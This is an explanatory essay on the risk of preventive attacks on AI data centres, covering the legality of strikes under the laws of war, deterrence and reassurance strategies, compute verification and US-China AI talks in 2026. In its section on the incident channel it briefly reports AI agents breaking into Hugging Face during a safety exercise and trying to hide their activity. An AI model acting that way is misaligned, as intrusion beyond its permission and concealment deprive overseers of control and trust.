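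### How the law treats shared sites

The laws of war have no separate category for "dual-use" sites, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A building is either a military objective or a civilian object, and an army may attack only the former. The standard definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective if it passes both parts of a test:

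1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The United States and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but both parts of the test are widely accepted as binding on all states.

A data centre that processes targeting information for an army probably qualifies as a military objective, even if most of its customers are banks. The banks still matter, because the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. If a strike kills nobody but stops people from being paid for a week, some would count the lost service, while others would count only deaths, injuries and physical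 damage. They also disagree about whether deleted data counts as a damaged "object". The legality of an attack on a cloud company with thousands of customers could depend on which of these views is accepted.

Fars's explanation of the March strike is hard to reconcile with these rules. If Iran attacked the Bahrain site to find out what the site was used for, it did not know that the site was a military objective. The treaty requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. Iran's later claim that an Amazon building supported American intelligence is a better legal argument, but it needs evidence about that particular building.

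Rezaei's threat is harder still to defend. Causing a stock market crash is not a military advantage in the usual sense, and an unfinished data centre does not yet contribute to military action. American legal doctrine permits attacks on some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for weapons, but most other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross reject that view. The United States might object if Iran applied a similar argument to American companies.

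Power stations raise the same problems, and Western governments have bombed them too. The United States and its allies wrecked much of Iraq's electricity supply in 1991, and NATO blacked out most of Serbia in 1999. NATO's spokesman said that electricity ran Serbia's military command systems, but he also told Serbs they could have their power back if their president accepted NATO's terms. The Kremlin's spokesman made much the same offer to Ukraine in 2022.

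In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, over the grid attacks of 2022–23. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes hit civilian objects, and that where a site might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The warrants are not convictions, Russia does not recognise the court's authority, and the attacks continued after the warrants were issued.

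Under this test, an attacker might argue that a data centre training a powerful new model had a military "purpose" because the finished model would run weapons or plan campaigns. The argument isn't absurd, since "purpose" covers intended future use. But the advantage also has to be definite, and an attacker who feared only that the model might one day shift the balance of power would be relying on a forecast. The argument is stronger if the developer has a contract to supply the finished model to the army.

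This test applies to attacks during a war. A government that wanted to start a war would also need a legal right to use force, which it usually lacks for a preventive attack, even against a military target.

### Are data centres now accepted as targets?

Armies have started to think of data centres as targets. Writers at the Modern War Institute call them "key terrain" and expect Russia and terrorist groups to take an interest in them too. The UAE is reconsidering its plans for a large AI site and may disperse the buildings or put some underground.

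That is different from accepting that states are allowed to attack them. Iran calls American technology companies legitimate targets, but one government's justification for its own attacks does not create a customary rule. That would require many states to carry out or tolerate such attacks because they thought the law allowed them. China's state media have taken the opposite position to Iran's, at least for Chinese sites. Global Times compared the idea of striking China's data centres with terrorism.

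The existing laws of war may already permit many attacks on data centres. As armed forces move more of their work to commercial clouds, more data centres will make an effective contribution to military action. To justify attacking one, a state would need good evidence of what that particular building did and a plausible claim that the civilian harm was not excessive.

### Would these attacks make a preventive strike easier?

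The Gulf strikes show that a state can use drones to put commercial data centres out of action for months. Military planners now have a real example, and some governments may find such attacks less shocking than before.

These cases provide much less evidence about the consequences a preventive attack would have for the attacker. Iran was already being bombed when it attacked a few Amazon data centres, so those attacks probably brought little extra retaliation. Russia had likewise already invaded Ukraine before it began bombing power stations heavily, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. By contrast, a government that attacked an AI leader in peacetime would be starting the conflict. Volt Typhoon did involve two nuclear powers at peace, but the hackers are not known to have caused any disruption, and they could have expected a much stronger American response if they had.

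The location of the Gulf sites may be a more important precedent, because they belonged to an American company but stood in other countries. American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to American-linked AI infrastructure abroad, so an attacker might hope that Washington would treat the loss as a commercial matter. The United States is expected to have around half of the global data centre market by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Stephen N R. If American developers put much of their most advanced computing in the other half, a rival could damage American AI without attacking American territory, which nuclear weapons protect best. But such an attack could end the American lead only if most of the sites that matter to it were abroad, and at present the largest ones are in the United States.

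A war fought for other reasons could also remove some of the obstacles to attacking data centres. In peacetime, a government that feared its rival's AI would have to accept the blame for starting a war and justify bombing a civilian industry. If the two were already at war, for example over Taiwan, it could justify bombing data centres by pointing to their work for the enemy's armed forces. It might then hit more of them, or keep hitting them after they had stopped mattering to the fighting, because it feared the rival's lead in AI.

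## What could lower the risk of attack?

In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive to its rival. He mostly has the United States and China in mind, but thinks much of his argument applies to other attackers, including AI companies that might sabotage their competitors.

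### Making an attack fail

Protection includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity. Its great advantage is that nobody has to believe a promise or a threat, because the defences already exist when the rival decides whether to attack.

Defences work best as a deterrent against expensive attacks. If wrecking an AI programme would be worth 100 to an attacker, and defences cut the chance of success from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected value of an attempt falls from 50 to 5. A missile campaign that costs 20 is then no longer worthwhile, but a cyberattack that costs 1 still is. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would need very little investment, which leaves the attacker little reason not to try.

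The defender pays for protection whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient unless the government convinces them that the measures are needed.

Allies could protect AI capacity by spreading it among themselves, so that losses in one country would not stop the work. American policy may be moving away from this. In November 2026 President Trump announced penalties for companies that build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His reasons seem to be economic, but the penalties could keep more American AI on territory that nuclear weapons protect and leave less of it elsewhere.

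Mueller's first strategy also allows a state to strike the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Between the United States and China, this could start the war the strategy is supposed to prevent, and he warns of that risk.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the defensive half into a policy for the United States. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to keep as many options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

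The counters address the fear behind a preventive attack. A government that expects to survive coming second has much less reason to attack a rival that is about to come first. If China adopted a similar policy, an American lead would frighten it less. But a rival may not be able to tell a counter to its weapons from preparation for an attack. The policy also would not reassure a government that believed superintelligence would defeat every counter.

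### When protection looks like a bid for dominance

A state has good reason to hide its AI projects or make them harder to damage if it expects sabotage, but also if it plans to dominate all other states and wants no interference.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington has such a plan. It also thinks a government with the plan would hide its main AI facilities 90 per cent of the time, and a merely cautious government 30 per cent of the time. If Beijing then discovers hidden facilities, it should raise its estimate to about 43 per cent. Ordinary backup capacity is much less alarming. If 90 per cent of governments with the plan and 80 per cent of cautious ones would build backup capacity, finding it raises the estimate only to 22 per cent.

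This is a reason to prefer measures that almost any careful operator would take. Mueller thinks most protective measures give a state little new power to attack, so they should frighten rivals less than new missiles would. That is probably right for a state with a modest lead. But if a rival fears the protected project itself, the owner's lack of missiles won't reassure it much.

Strong defences take years to build, and a rival that sees the work begin may attack before sabotage becomes harder. Starting the work before either side thinks the other is close to superintelligence would avoid much of this danger.

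### Threatening to retaliate

The United States and China already have the military forces to do each other terrible damage, so threatening retaliation costs them much less than protecting every part of an AI industry. Deterrence works best against a large, open attack.

A threat to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI would probably be too weak to deter an attack. A state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its programme to destroy a better one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might doubt that the victim would follow through.

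Covert sabotage makes retaliation even less certain, because the victim may not know who attacked. Suppose an attack would bring the attacker a gain of 10, and retaliation would bring it a loss of 50. If retaliation were certain, the attack would be foolish. But if the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, and then a 30 per cent chance of deciding to retaliate, the attacker's expected loss is only 7.5. That is less than its gain, so it goes ahead.

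Mueller notes that attacks that are easy to conceal tend to do less damage, so the gain may also be small. Better ways of tracing attacks would still help, and he considers them one of the few measures with no obvious drawback. They would discourage sabotage without making anyone else less secure.

A government can make its threats more believable, but each method causes problems of its own:

- It can announce exactly what will bring retaliation. Rivals may then do everything just short of that, and leaders dislike losing their freedom to choose.
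- It can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. American and Russian leaders have nonetheless failed to carry out several such threats in the past decade.
- It can place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. This puts those civilians in danger, and the laws of war tell states to keep military objectives away from populated areas where they can.
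- It can automate the response. That removes any doubt about the leader's nerve, but also any chance for the leader to notice a mistake.

In another chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries that automation could lead to a "flash war". Automated systems on both sides would react to each other so quickly that serious harm would occur before any human understood what had started. He doubts that hotlines would be fast enough unless governments prepared for such a crisis beforehand.

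### Reassuring the rival

Besides using protection and threats to make an attack look worse, a state can make peace look better by reassuring its rival. Reassurance matters most when the rival government thinks it is doomed if it waits, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller observes that the United States would have no Chinese attack to deter if Chinese leaders were happy to live with American leadership in AI. He thinks that is too much to hope for at present, and that reassurance may work better on other countries.

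In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Washington would make this official doctrine, be open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. He combines the promise with better intelligence, resilience, and enough investment that the United States never falls decisively behind. He proposes this approach, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", as an alternative to deterrence by threatened sabotage.

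Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The promise would also be weakest when it mattered most, since a state that expected permanent subordination next year would have little to lose by breaking it. Before then, it could still do some good, because a government with a public doctrine against such attacks would find it harder to plan them. For example, the exercise that CNAS recommended on stopping China from developing AGI would be awkward to hold.

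Mazarr's investment proposal is harder to reconcile with the rest of his plan, since if both countries spend whatever it takes to avoid falling behind, they are racing. He is relaxed about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would think the plan provides much less security.

Mueller warns that reputations change slowly. People notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they believe actions over words. Racing hard for an AI lead would make rivals more difficult to reassure, but slowing down might not earn much trust either.

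### Could the leader commit to sharing the benefits?

In the worked example from Fearon's model, both states would avoid war if the rising state could commit to giving the other 0.45 a year forever. But as Delaney argues, a state with a decisive advantage could break such a promise without fear of punishment.

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI must address what happens after the leader becomes strong. Mueller suggests that these benefits should be continuous and depend on good behaviour, and that agreements should give both sides as little reason as possible to cheat. He mentions joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese firms. He also thinks a group of countries developing AI together might reassure Beijing, even without China as a member, provided America's allies seemed able to restrain Washington.

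Brundage proposes giving countries that follow common safety and security rules early access to commercial AI products and some technical knowledge. These countries could also buy advanced chips, possibly with a switch that would disable the chips remotely if the buyer broke the rules.

A switch that lets the leader turn off the chips it supplies would help it enforce an agreement, but would do little to reassure a buyer that fears domination, because the buyer's computing power would depend on the leader's goodwill. Giving away chips without a switch would be a stronger commitment because the leader could not take it back. But a rival might later use those chips for weapons, so a cautious leader is less likely to make this offer, even though it would be more reassuring.

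A state could instead leave its own AI open to attack, so that others could punish it for abusing its lead. Mueller doubts this would be easy to arrange for an industry as large and varied as America's, most of which the government does not own. Leaving AI exposed would also undo the protection that his first strategy recommends, so no state can get the full benefit of both.

### Is secrecy or speed the greater danger?

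Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten the period by developing AGI faster and more openly. Governments and companies would let others see test results, the amount of computing power in use and some facts about each new system, but would not have to publish their models.

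She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If several governments' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders might misread each other less often.

Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He argues that developers already cut corners to keep up with each other, and that the three leading companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. He notes that outside testing of new models now takes days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Governments had decades to get used to nuclear weapons, but the balance in AI could change within weeks, which might push a frightened government to strike on incomplete information.

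Kreps and Brundage differ partly because they expect different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Speeding up the transition is more attractive if it would shorten 20 years of confusion than if the change is only two years away.

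In a hypothetical case where the chance of a preventive attack is 1 per cent a year during a 20-year period of ambiguity, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Shortening the period to three years lowers the total only if the yearly risk stays below about 6.5 per cent. Powell's work gives a reason to think the yearly risk might go higher, because the faster power shifts, the harder it is for the rising state to offer enough concessions to prevent an attack.

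Kreps's argument also holds only if states that develop AI quickly do so openly. She acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and suggests moving in small, verifiable steps. In a close race, even small steps can put a state at a disadvantage.

Disclosing the size of an AI lead calms a rival that has overestimated it but may alarm one that has underestimated it. When Gilpatric made American nuclear superiority public in 1961, he ended American fears of a Soviet lead, but Soviet leaders learned that Washington knew how far behind they were. A state leading in AI might do better to be open first about how it controls and uses its systems, which can reassure a rival without confirming the size of the lead, though the rival would still want proof.

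### Why AI promises are hard to check

In the collection's last chapter, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so a state can disguise one as the other. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses, which might show a rival where to attack.

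They propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI as a whole. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to have verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts at good prices, to avoid being shut out of large markets, or to get state help with compliance costs.

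This could reduce false alarms about weapons that already exist. It would help less with the fear of a future lead, because a company could obey every rule while training a very powerful model for civilian customers, then hand it to the army a year later. The states that most need to trust each other would also have to join the same cartel.

Brundage is more hopeful about verification, at least for the most advanced systems, because those systems need huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could try to account for how a country uses its computing power, to limit the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and inspectors can account for 90. A secret project that needs 30 units for a year would take three years on the other ten. But if researchers found a way to do the same work with a third of the computing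 power, the project would take only one year. Brundage recognises this problem, and also that outsiders may not know who controls a data centre in another country.

He would back the rules with trade penalties and, in extreme cases, a coalition's threat of force. He says using force this way would differ from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a clear standard. A government that had agreed to the standard would accept that distinction, but one that hadn't might see a preventive attack with a better excuse.

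### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit led to a Board of Trade, which Trump credits with a fairer trading relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Talks on AI also grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations in September. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

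At the September summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The Trump administration now uses that name for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that either government expects AI far better than humans at nearly everything. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

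The incident channel could help states identify attackers. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity. If agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company in a similar way, Beijing might mistake the accident for American sabotage. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it, but a state that had carried out sabotage would have good reason to send the same warning.

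In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He adds that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. This belief makes cooperation harder, but it also gives China less reason to attack.

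Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and compare ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' discussion of AI on 19 November, but not a separate session of the dialogue.

The main result of the talks between Trump and Xi was an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then said in the same interview that it covered major operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans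 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a vaguer remark by Xi that AI should remain "under human control". Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The understanding would make Brundage's flash war less likely if both governments kept to it. It would do little to stop a preventive attack, which human leaders would order deliberately. Neither government has publicly promised not to attack or sabotage the other's AI, and neither has offered to share the gains from a breakthrough.

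Competition continued around the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in other countries' data centres. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. At the same press conference he updated his old slogan to "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Mueller advises leading states to avoid this kind of claim. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
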